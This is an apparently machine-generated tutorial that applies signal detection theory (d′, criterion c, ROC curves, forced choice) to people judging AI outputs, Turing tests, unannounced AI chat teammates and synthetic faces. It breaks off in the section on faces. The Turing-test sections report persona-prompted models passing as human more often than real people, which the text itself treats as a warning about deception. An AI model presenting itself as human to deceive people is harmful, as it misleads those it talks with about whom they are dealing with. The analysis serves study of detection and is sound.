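# Separating rater bias from real discrimination in human judgments of AI outputs

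## How signal detection separates bias from discrimination

Researchers ask people whether a chat partner is a human or a machine. Companies ask them whether an AI system's answer contains a mistake or could do harm, and developers train new models on these judgments. The judgments are usually summarized as percentages. For example, raters might catch 80% of the errors or take the chatbot for a human half of the time.

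The percentage of errors a rater catches depends on both discrimination and response bias. Discrimination is how well the rater distinguishes flawed answers from sound ones. Response bias is a tendency to favor one judgment, such as "flawed", regardless of the item. Neither term refers to prejudice here. A suspicious rater who flags nearly everything will catch nearly every error, and so will an expert, so their percentages will be about the same. Signal detection theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty, measures discrimination and bias with separate numbers.

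Signal detection theory grew out of wartime engineering. Radar and sonar operators had to decide whether a faint trace was an enemy submarine or nothing, and *Statistical Decision Theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) traces the terms "hit" and "false alarm" to that work. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) stated the general problem, in which an observer receives a varying voltage and must decide whether its source is noise or a signal plus noise. *The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the model to human vision, and observers in its two experiments tended towards the best possible decisions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* credits the underlying idea, that a perception is a noisy measurement, to Gustav Fechner, who wrote in 1860 about how heavy a weight feels in the hand.

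Medicine had a similar problem. In 1949, L. H. Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), people found this disturbing and mysterious until they discovered that part of the disagreement came from different response biases. Some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they reported disease.

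### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose a rater reads AI-written answers one at a time and flags those that seem flawed. Each answer already has a reference label, which is someone's earlier verdict on whether it is flawed. For scoring, this label counts as the truth, wherever it came from.

In the language of the theory, the items that have the property the rater is looking for are signal items and the rest are noise items. Here the flawed answers are the signal and the sound answers are the noise, which sounds backwards but is only a leftover from radar. Flagging an answer is a "yes". Each verdict then falls into one of four boxes:

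| | Rater flags it ("yes") | Rater passes it ("no") |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer (signal) | Hit | Miss |
| Sound answer (noise) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of flawed answers. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of sound answers. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so a yes/no test gives exactly two independent numbers per rater, and any summary that combines them into one number loses information.

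It also follows that the test has to include both flawed and sound answers. If a study shows raters 100 flawed answers and they flag 80, the result fits a careful reader and someone who flags four in five answers without reading them equally well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such one-sided tests as a surprisingly common mistake.

Suppose two raters each read 100 flawed and 100 sound answers. Rater A flags 80 of the flawed answers and 40 of the sound ones. Rater B flags 60 and 20. A judges 80 + 60 = 140 of the 200 answers correctly, and B judges 60 + 80 = 140 correctly. Both are 70% accurate, but A flags 120 answers and B flags only 80. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether A is better at spotting flaws or just more willing to flag answers.

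### Two overlapping bell curves

Signal detection theory assumes that before giving a verdict, the rater has some amount of evidence that the answer is flawed, such as a date that looks wrong or a step in the argument that does not follow. The theory treats all of this evidence as a single number that only the rater has access to. The number varies because some flaws are more obvious than others, some sound answers look odd, and the same answer may strike the same rater differently later in the day.

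When plotted, the evidence of a flaw across all the sound answers forms a bell curve. The flawed answers form a second bell curve further to the right, because on average they give more evidence of a flaw. The two curves overlap, so a sound answer can look worse than a flawed one. A rater who flags that sound answer is responding to how bad it looked, not guessing.

The rater sets a criterion, a point on the evidence scale, and flags every output that falls to the right of it. H is the share of the flawed curve to the right of the criterion, and F is the share of the sound curve to the right of it. Both rise when the criterion moves left and fall when it moves right, so H can rise while F falls only if the curves move apart or get narrower.

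In the standard version of the model, both curves are normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation. This equal-variance assumption lets analysts use z-scores to reconstruct the whole model from H and F alone. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a share p of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can compute z-scores. The function Φ turns a z-score back into a proportion. Proportions of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z-score, so analysts first move them slightly towards 0.5.

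We set the mean of the sound curve at 0 and both standard deviations at 1, and call the mean of the flawed curve d′ (read "d-prime"). The rater's line is at some point k.

- The share of the sound curve to the right of k is F = Φ(−k), so k = −z(F).
- The share of the flawed curve to the right of k is H = Φ(d′ − k), so z(H) = d′ − k.

Substituting the first into the second gives the measure of discrimination, which psychologists call sensitivity:

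**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the means of the two curves in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that the curves coincide and the rater cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart.

Bias is the position of the line relative to neutral ground. The neutral point is where the two curves cross, halfway between the means, at d′/2. Subtracting that from k gives

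**c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2**

A c of 0 means that the line sits at the crossing point. A negative c means that it lies to the left, so the rater leans towards "yes", and a positive c means a lean towards "no". For the two raters:

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.842 | −0.253 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Rater B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.253 | −0.842 | 1.10 | +0.29 |

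So A is no better than B at telling flawed outputs from good ones. A just flags them on weaker suspicion. If a company wanted B to catch 80 flaws instead of 60, it could ask B to do the same, though B would also raise 20 more false alarms. A course on recognising flaws would be the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov report that quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their response bias changes. That diagnosis has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at telling faulty items from good ones.

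Older work often measures bias with β instead of c. β is the height of the signal curve at the rater's line divided by the height of the noise curve there, about 0.72 for A and 1.38 for B. Many authors now recommend c, partly because, unlike β, it doesn't change with d′ when the line stays at the same distance from the neutral point.

Ashby and Wenger point to thousands of applications in which a stronger signal mostly raised d′ without moving the criterion, and a change in rewards and penalties mostly moved the criterion without changing d′. This is good evidence that the model separates discrimination from bias, though not perfectly. They also note that the model has two free parameters and a yes/no test supplies only two numbers, so it fits any pair of H and F perfectly, and a single pair can never show that it is wrong. The equal-variance assumption is the weakest part of the model, and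 where it fails, d′ changes with the criterion.

### What happens to percent correct

A and B happened to get the same percentage correct because their biases are mirror images. A third rater, who flags an answer only when nearly certain, flags 29 of the 100 flawed answers and 5 of the 100 sound ones. This rater's d′ is 1.09, practically the same as A's and B's, and c is +1.10. The rater's accuracy is only (29 + 95) / 200, or 62%, which is clearly worse than theirs. The lower accuracy comes from the rater's strong reluctance to flag, since all three are equally good at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

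The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example of two people taking a memory test for faces. One scored 84% and the other 74%, but both had a d′ of about 2. The second person recognised 98% of the old faces but also called half of the new faces old.

Percent correct is a count of right verdicts, but using it to measure ability requires an assumption about how the evidence is distributed, just as using d′ does. d′ assumes two overlapping bell curves, while percent correct assumes two overlapping rectangles, with evidence spread evenly across each. If the evidence were distributed that way, moving the decision criterion within the overlap would trade misses for false alarms one for one, and accuracy would stay the same. This assumption can be tested, and the data have not supported it.

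There is a second trouble with percent correct, and in practice it is often the larger one. It depends on the base rate, the share of signal items among all the items judged. If p is the base rate, then

**accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)**

Half of the answers in the example were flawed. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed. Rater A catches 80 of those and correctly passes 540 of the 900 sound ones, so A is right 620 times, or 62%. Rater B catches 60 and correctly passes 720, so B is right 780 times, or 78%. A person who approves every answer without reading it is right 900 times, or 90%.

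| Share of answers that are flawed | Rater A | Rater B | Third rater | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 78% | 88% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% | 62% | 36% | 10% |

In the top row, accuracy ranks the raters by their reluctance to flag, so the rater who makes no effort to find flaws comes first. In the bottom row the order is reversed, even though each rater's ability to detect flaws is the same in both rows. Accuracy in a study where half the items were flawed is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a product where one answer in ten is flawed, and accuracy percentages from two studies with different base rates are not comparable.

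d′ and c do not contain p, so they carry over for as long as H and F do. Real raters may not hold H and F fixed. Someone who notices that flaws are rare will tend to flag less, and sensibly so, since the best criterion depends on the base rate and on the costs of the two kinds of error. But a shift of that sort turns up in c, where it belongs.

### The ROC curve and the forced choice

Suppose we tell rater B to flag anything that looks even slightly doubtful. B's line moves to the left, and the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F both rise. Plotting H against F for every possible position of the line gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from radio engineering. The curve runs from the lower left, where the rater flags nothing and both rates are 0, to the upper right, where the rater flags everything and both are 1.

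The three raters in the example all lie on one such curve. Plotted as (F, H), the third rater is at (0.05, 0.29), B at (0.20, 0.60) and A at (0.40, 0.80). A rater who changes only their criterion moves along this curve. Raters with different discrimination lie on different curves, which bulge further towards the upper left corner as discrimination improves. A rater who guesses lies on the diagonal, where H equals F.

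A single session is enough to draw an ROC curve if raters give graded ratings, for example from 1 ("surely sound") to 5 ("surely flawed"). Landy explains the procedure in *Signal Detection Theory*. The analyst first counts only the 5s as flags and calculates the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F), then repeats the calculation with 4s and 5s as flags, then with everything from 3 up, then with everything from 2 up. Five grades therefore give four points on the curve.

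The extra points from a graded scale make the theory testable. If the two bell curves are normal and equally wide, the ROC curve becomes a straight line with a slope of 1 when both axes are in z-scores. In a rival family of models, a person either detects the flaw or does not, with nothing in between, and guesses on some trials. In one simple version, the ROC curve plotted without z-scores consists of two straight segments that meet at a corner. Researchers have argued about these shapes for decades, mostly in studies of memory and perception.

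The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes a rater's discrimination across all criteria. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed answer gives the rater more evidence of a flaw than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect rater.

This connects the yes/no test with another kind of task, the two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). Here the rater sees one flawed and one sound answer side by side and has to say which is the flawed one. There is no line to draw. The rater just picks whichever looks worse. Under the bell-curve model the chance of being right takes a few steps to work out:

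- The evidence from the flawed answer has mean d′ and variance 1. The evidence from the sound answer has mean 0 and variance 1.
- The rater is right when the first number minus the second is above zero.
- If the two are independent, the difference is itself normally distributed, with mean d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2.
- The chance that such a difference is above zero is Φ(d′/√2).

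For A, B and the third rater alike, that is Φ(1.095/1.414) = Φ(0.774), or about 78%.

It remains to show that this is also the area under the curve. Landy does it by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips. Each strip belongs to one position of the criterion. Its height is the small share of flawed answers whose evidence lies exactly at that position. Its width runs from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot, which is 1 − F, the share of sound answers whose evidence lies below that position. Height times width is therefore the chance that a flawed answer lands at this level and a sound one lands somewhere beneath it. Add up all the strips and the sum is the chance that the flawed answer outranks the sound one, whatever the level. That is precisely the forced-choice score, and so

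**AUC = forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)**

The first equality holds for evidence distributions of any shape, because the argument using strips doesn't assume a bell curve. Only the second requires normal curves with equal spread. In *Triangles in ROC space*, Macmillan and Creelman (1996) credit the general result to the psychologist David Green, who published it in 1964.

The same rater scores 70% when judging answers singly and 78% when judging them in pairs, with no change in their ability to discriminate. Even with a neutral criterion, a d′ of 1.10 yields only about 71% on single answers. A reported accuracy of 78% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task the raters did.

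Forced choice is often an easy way to measure discrimination separately from bias, but it has two limits. Raters may favour one position, such as the answer on the right or the one they read last, and the 78% holds only for a rater without such a preference. The task also has no yes/no criterion, so it cannot show how readily a rater would flag an answer presented alone. What raters let through in ordinary use depends on that readiness as well as on discrimination.

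### Scores below zero

A rater who guesses has a d′ of 0, however biased the guesses are. For example, flagging nine in ten answers at random gives H = F = 0.90, so d′ = 0 and c = −1.28.

A negative d′ means that H is lower than F, so the rater flags sound answers more often than flawed ones. If a rater flags 40 of the 100 flawed answers and 80 of the 100 sound ones, d′ is −1.10 and the AUC is 0.22. This rater would pick the wrong answer in 78 pairs out of 100, and guessing would not consistently produce that many errors. The verdicts carry as much information as those of rater A, and reversing them all would give a decent detector of flaws.

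A discrimination score below zero is often due to chance. In a small sample, a pure guesser scores slightly below zero about as often as slightly above, so the first thing to check is whether the score is reliably different from zero. Stanislaw and Todorov also cite response confusion, where people press "yes" when they mean "no". Ashby and Wenger see only two explanations for a reliably negative score, which are that the participant is deceiving the experimenter or is using a highly suboptimal decision rule. The second is plausible with AI answers. If the flawed answers in a test happen to be more fluent and confident, a rater who treats fluency as a sign of quality will tend to favor them, and trying harder will not help. Wrong reference labels would also produce a negative score, so it is worth checking them before blaming the rater.

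### Measures that claim to assume nothing

Since d′ depends on normal curves of equal width, many researchers have looked for a substitute that does not. The most popular is A′ ("A-prime"), which Irwin Pollack and Donald Norman proposed in 1964 as an estimate of the area under the ROC curve from a single point.

The reasoning is geometric. Mark the rater's point on the plot and join it with straight lines to the lower left and upper right corners. The rater could reach any point on those lines by guessing on some of the items, so the true curve should not run below them. A similar argument rules out a region above the point. What remains between the two is uncertain, and A′ counts half of it. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is

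**A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]**

The calculation of A′ doesn't use a normal distribution, and many users took this to mean that the measure assumes nothing about distributions. Macmillan and Creelman counted 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited the papers behind A′ and its companion measure of bias, and read a sample of 40. Of these, 28 applied the measures to data, and 25 of those justified the choice by saying that the measures were nonparametric or made no assumptions about distributions.

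Macmillan and Creelman object that A′ rests on assumptions even when no one states them. All the pairs of H and F that give the same A′ form a curve, and using A′ as a pure measure of discrimination assumes that a rater who changes only the criterion will move along that curve. This in turn implies a shape for the two underlying distributions of evidence. When discrimination is poor, they are close to logistic distributions, which look much like normal ones. When discrimination is good, they are close to rectangular, a shape that percent correct also assumes and that measured ROC curves do not support.

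Raters A and B both have an A′ of 0.79, but the third rater has 0.77. If the bell-curve model is right, all three discriminate equally well, and the third rater's A′ is lower only because that rater is more cautious. The gap is small, as it is in Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, where d′ is 2 and A′ is 0.89, compared with an area under the curve of 0.92.

Stanislaw and Todorov cite work by Wayne Donaldson suggesting that A′ may do better than d′ when the two curves are normal but differ in width. That seems a fair defence of A′ as an approximation, but it does not show that A′ is free of assumptions. The area under a full ROC curve comes close to being free of them, but it requires graded ratings or a forced choice, because a single pair of H and F does not contain enough information, whatever the formula.

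### Which items count as the signal

The last trap is that the sign of c depends on which answers are treated as the signal. The mathematics doesn't require these to be the flawed ones. Another researcher could call the sound answers the signal and treat "this is fine" as the "yes". Rater A's hit rate is then the share of sound answers that A passes, 0.60, and the false-alarm rate is the share of flawed answers that A passes, 0.20. Rater B had these same rates under the original labelling. d′ is still 1.10, and measures derived from it are unchanged, but c has gone from −0.29 to +0.29. A's verdicts are the same, but A now appears to lean the other way, and in a sense does, because a lean towards "flawed" is a lean away from "fine".

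Formulas and terms also differ between sources. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign in c, so that negative values mean a lean towards "no". An earlier web version of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry mixed the two conventions. Its text gave a c of −1 to a participant who said "old" too readily, but its formula left out the minus sign and would have given +1. Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the noise curve instead of from the midpoint, which gives A a positive value (0.25) even though A leans towards "yes", and puts B at 0.84. In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone, so a reported sensitivity of 0.80 may be a hit rate, like rater A's H, rather than a d′.

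All of these conventions are valid, but a c reported in one study can't be interpreted in another without its definition. In an experiment on chatbots, for example, the signal may be either the machine or the human. A participant biased toward answering "machine" will have a negative c if the machine is the signal and a positive c if the human is.

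## Telling chatbots from people in Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably do this. Modern Turing tests usually report a pass rate, the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for a human. A machine can reach a pass rate of 50% or more even when interrogators distinguish it from people quite well, though many readers take such a rate to mean that people cannot tell the two apart.

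### Judging one witness at a time

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a simplified two-party version of the test. Each interrogator talked to a single witness for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a person or an AI. The 402 interrogators came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The witness was a real person, one of OpenAI's language models (GPT-4 or GPT-3.5), or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen instructed both language models to play a terse, slightly sassy young person who spells badly. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its conversations, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%.

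The title of the paper rests on a comparison of 54% with 50%, but 50% isn't the chance level in this kind of test, because an interrogator who is only guessing may say "human" often or rarely. GPT-4's 54% should therefore be compared with the 67% for real people. With people as the signal and "human" as the "yes":

**d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.54) = 0.440 − 0.100 = 0.34**

**c = −(0.440 + 0.100) / 2 = −0.27**

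So the interrogators discriminated weakly between chatbots and people, and were biased towards answering "human". They gave that answer in nearly half of all games, although only a quarter of the witnesses were people.

The evidence for even this weak discrimination is thin. Jones and Bergen report that people passed significantly more often than GPT-4 (p = 0.017), but a plain comparison of the two percentages, with about 100 games on each side, gives a p-value closer to 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 0 to 0.7. Each interrogator gave only one verdict, so the two rates pool hundreds of people who probably had different thresholds for judging a witness human. This pooling lowers d′. If everyone has the same d′ and their thresholds are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the pooled value is d′ divided by √(1 + s²). The typical interrogator's d′ may therefore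 have been somewhat higher than the pooled estimate of 0.34.

The study included ELIZA to check that interrogators could detect a poor imitation, and they did, with a d′ of 1.21. This shows that the interrogators were not all guessing, but it doesn't establish 50% as the right benchmark for GPT-4.

Interrogators' bias toward one verdict also makes pass rates from different years hard to compare. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators mistook a third of real people for machines because they now expect AI to be good, and that such mistakes should become more common as expectations rise. If interrogators grew so suspicious that they called real people human only half the time, but their discrimination stayed the same, GPT-4's pass rate would drop from 54% to Φ(−0.34), or 37%, even though the model had not changed.

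A much larger two-party test shows the same bias. In Human or Not, an online game from 2023, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. According to *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games with personalized models, players were right in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against bots. If half of the games were against bots, players would have recognized people 76% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 0.96 and a c of about −0.23, so the low score against bots is partly due to a bias toward answering "human".

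### Choosing between two witnesses

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) went back to Turing's arrangement, in which an interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen and then picks the human. Because the interrogator must choose one of the two, a general readiness to say "human" cannot help the machine, and guessing would give 50%. In 1,023 five-minute games, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific took turns as interrogators and witnesses. Some models had a "persona" prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others had only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human.

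Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73% of games, so they were right in only 27%. Since forced-choice accuracy is Φ(d′/√2), we can work backwards:

**d′ = √2 × z(0.27) = 1.414 × (−0.613) = −0.87**

The same calculation for the other witnesses, and for a later set of 15-minute games, gives:

| AI witness | Interrogators picked the AI | Interrogators were right | d′ |
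|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% | −0.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 44% | −0.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 62% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, persona (15 minutes) | 59% | 41% | −0.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona (15 minutes) | 56% | 44% | −0.2 |
| ELIZA (15 minutes) | 17% | 83% | 1.4 |

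Interrogators did tell GPT-4.5 and people apart, but they usually labelled GPT-4.5 as the human and the person as the AI. The undergraduates judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 69% of games and the Prolific group did so in 76%, so the result was not due to chance. AI-generated faces can produce the same kind of reversal.

*AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the results, quotes Jones as saying, "It's relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans." This is a fair warning about deception, and if anything too mild, because an interrogator who is wrong 73% of the time does worse than one who tosses a coin. But GPT-4.5 wasn't literally indistinguishable from humans. If its messages had been a random draw from the messages people write, interrogators would have picked it as the human half of the time.

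Jones and Bergen answer this objection by pointing out that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed, one of them might regularly win, and a machine could likewise be better than most people at coming across as human. This seems right, since interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some picked ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. These arguments support the claim that GPT-4.5 passes for a person, but they don't make the model indistinguishable from the people it played against.

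LLaMA's 56%, which looks closer to real indistinguishability, averages two different results. Prolific interrogators picked LLaMA as the human in 65% of games (d′ about −0.5), and undergraduates did so in 45% (d′ about 0.2). In general, a score near 50% can occur when some interrogators read a cue correctly and others read it backwards.

Near-chance accuracy can also come from too little data. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to give it away. After 36 games, 17 of the final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Excluding the undecided verdicts, judges were right 52% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 67%. The model met the researchers' preregistered criterion, but a test this small can't rule out that judges are right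 nearly two-thirds of the time.

### Missing information and unused information

If interrogators in a very large test were right exactly half of the time, there would be two possible explanations. The machine's messages might contain nothing that distinguishes them from human ones, or they might contain clues that the interrogators missed. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. Training or better tools could fix a failure of readout, but no interrogator could overcome a complete failure of encoding.

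To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues used written answers instead of live conversation. The answers came from the Strange Stories test, in which people read short scenes involving deception, irony or misunderstanding and explain in their own words what a character is thinking. The researchers kept only answers that earned full marks, so that nobody could identify the machine by its mistakes. They paired human answers with answers from GPT-4 (119 pairs) and later GPT-5 (120 pairs). They did not instruct the models to imitate a person.

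Each of 3,824 people then read one story and one pair of answers. Half had to pick the answer written by AI, and half the answer written by a person. Four different people judged each combination of pair, answer order and question. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as interrogators, each judging answers from its own model. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, had already asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who had taken no part in the conversations to judge Turing test transcripts.

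| Interrogator | AI answers from | d′, find the AI | d′, find the person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 2.05 |

People told chatbots from humans better than chance in all four conditions, but did much worse against GPT-5. As an interrogator, GPT-5 did far better than people on the same pairs.

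Zhao and colleagues counted "the first answer" as the "yes", so their c measures a preference for the first or second position, not a lean towards "human". They also calculated d′ as z(H) − z(F), which doesn't adjust for the interrogator seeing two answers at once. Dividing by √2 puts their figures on the same scale as those for the three-party test and gives people averages of about 0.87 against GPT-4 and 0.37 against GPT-5. They computed d′ separately for each pair of answers, from four judgments in each order. With their correction for perfect scores, a pair that everyone judged correctly gets z(0.9) − z(0.1), or 2.56, and no average can exceed that. GPT-5's scores of about 2 are therefore close to the maximum and probably understate its ability.

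GPT-4's score of −1.11 is the strangest result in the table. Identifying the AI's answer also identifies the person's, yet GPT-4 did moderately well when asked to find the AI's answer and very badly when asked to find the person's. This happened because it tended to pick the longer answer in both tasks, and the longer answer was usually its own.

That is a response bias, but c doesn't measure it because it concerns the content of the answers, not their position. If such a preference raises the score in one task as much as it lowers it in the other, averaging the two scores cancels it out. GPT-4's average is close to zero, so it could hardly tell the answers apart. People showed a milder version of the pattern, especially against GPT-5. A study that asked only "which is the AI?" would have put their d′ at 0.77, and one that asked only "which is the person?" at 0.27.

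### What a classifier can establish

To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to predict which answer in each pair came from a person. It used 12 features of the text, including length, typing errors, punctuation and needless repetition. It chose correctly in 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. On the scale of the three-party test, those figures correspond to d′ values of about 3.0 and 2.0, far above what people achieved, which shows that people used only part of the information in the text.

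A second set of regressions predicted the interrogators' choices from the same features to show which ones they relied on. Against GPT-4, people relied heavily on length and correctly treated longer answers as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not much longer than human ones, and the useful clues were now dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors, but many people still judged by length. When asked to find the AI, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week made better use of the new clues and discriminated better. This suggests that part of the decline from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from outdated habits, although the classifier's lower score shows that the task had also become harder.

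GPT-5 used the clues well but described poorly how it used them. For example, it said in its explanations that greater detail was a sign of AI, but in its choices it took detail as a sign of a person. People's explanations matched their choices more closely.

An interrogator answers "yes" to some set of texts, and H − F is the probability that a human text falls into that set minus the probability that a machine text does. The largest such difference over all possible sets is the total variation distance between the two sources, so no interrogator can have a higher H − F. A classifier's H − F is therefore a lower bound on this distance, but a low value doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

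*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated judges could tell which of two conversations had a human witness, using 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party test. The original human interrogators were right on 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was right on 89%, and DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the same transcripts, was right on 78%. The transcripts therefore contained useful information, although a classifier based on word frequencies was right on only 47%, which on its own would have suggested that they didn't.

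In the three-party test, human interrogators were right in only 40% of the games against models with a persona, while GPTZero did about as well with the persona as without it. The transcripts still contained plenty of evidence of which witness was the machine, so the models passed because the interrogators failed to use that evidence. The persona also misled other language models. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96% without a persona to 59% with one.

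It would be unfair to conclude that people ignored something obvious, because Zhao and colleagues trained their classifier on pairs with known answers, while each human interrogator saw a single pair without any practice. Hager and colleagues point out that the best automated judges were newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on similar output. Clues like punctuation are also specific to particular models and prompts. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which works nothing like a modern language model, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognized ELIZA every time.

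### AI teammates that nobody announced

Interrogators in a Turing test know they may be talking to a machine. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested people who had no such warning. Participants joined online groups of three and spent ten minutes in a text discussion, either ranking survival gear, debating a dilemma about a self-driving car or inventing a film plot. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AI agents that were either supportive or argumentative. Afterwards, 786 participants labeled each of their two teammates "human", "AI" or "not sure", giving 1,572 judgments.

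| Teammate | "AI" | "Not sure" | "Human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 110 | 358 | 685 |
| Person | 245 | 147 | 495 | 887 |

With AI teammates as the signal, the hit rate was 217/685 (0.317) and the false-alarm rate was 245/887 (0.276), giving a d′ of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257). Estimates for the three tasks ranged from −0.02 to 0.22. In groups with two people and one AI, where the comparison is cleanest, d′ was 0.02 for argumentative agents and −0.07 for supportive ones. The confidence intervals for all of these estimates include zero.

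Yan and colleagues state that they left "not sure" answers out of the hit and false-alarm rates, but the totals of 685 and 887 include them. The published rates therefore count "not sure" as a failure to say "AI". Removing these answers gives a hit rate of 0.377 and a false-alarm rate of 0.331. d′ stays at about 0.12, because participants were unsure about AI and human teammates almost equally often (16% and 17%). The criterion c falls from 0.54 to 0.37. With AI as the signal, both values of c indicate a bias towards answering "human". Treating "not sure" as a middle grade between "human" and "AI" keeps all the data and gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.52, which is barely better than guessing.

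The lean towards "human" was stronger than Yan and colleagues suggest. They call it slight because they measured it with β, which was 1.065, close to the neutral value of 1. But β equals e raised to the power c × d′, so when d′ is almost zero, β is close to 1 even if participants are strongly biased. A c of 0.54, or even 0.37, is a substantial lean. The lean is understandable, since the researchers had told participants they would be working with other participants.

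Participants showed a weak ability to tell AI teammates from real people on a seven-point humanness scale, which the three labels were too coarse to reveal. They rated AI teammates 5.10 and real people 5.40. This difference is only about 0.18 standard deviations, but it is statistically significant and falls within the confidence interval for d′.

As in the other studies, there was enough information to tell AI teammates from people. A classifier based on features such as tone, vocabulary and the share of function words (like "the" and "of") separated the two with an AUC of 0.983 in groups it had not seen. Removing response times made almost no difference. In groups with one AI, the classifier correctly identified it 95% of the time.

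Yan and colleagues also looked for individuals who were good at spotting AI. They calculated d′ for each participant, found a mean of −0.012 (SD 0.697), and concluded that discrimination was uniformly poor. They found no reliable link with AI literacy, personality or demographics. This analysis is weak because each participant made only two judgments. For someone who judged one AI and one person, the correction for extreme rates allows only three scores: −1.35, 0 and 1.35. A skilled detector and a lucky guesser would both get 1.35. Scores this noisy would hide most real differences between people, so we can't tell from this study whether some participants were much better than others.

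## Training people to recognise AI-generated images

People take some AI-generated faces for real more often than they do photographs of real people. Researchers have tried to correct this by teaching people what to look for, so that they can recognise a synthetic image without a disclosure label. But someone who catches more fakes after training may have learned to see the difference or just become more suspicious of every image. With AI-generated images as the signal, better discrimination raises d′, while greater suspicion lowers c.

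### Faces that look more real than photographs

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, compared super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces, with two control groups of ordinary ability. One control group was paid through Prolific and the other was made up of volunteers from a research database. Participants saw one face at a time and answered "real" or "not real". The set contained 80 photographs and 80 synthetic faces from Nvidia's image generator StyleGAN3. Super-recognisers called 41% of the synthetic faces "not real", compared with 31% for the paid controls and 30% for the volunteers.

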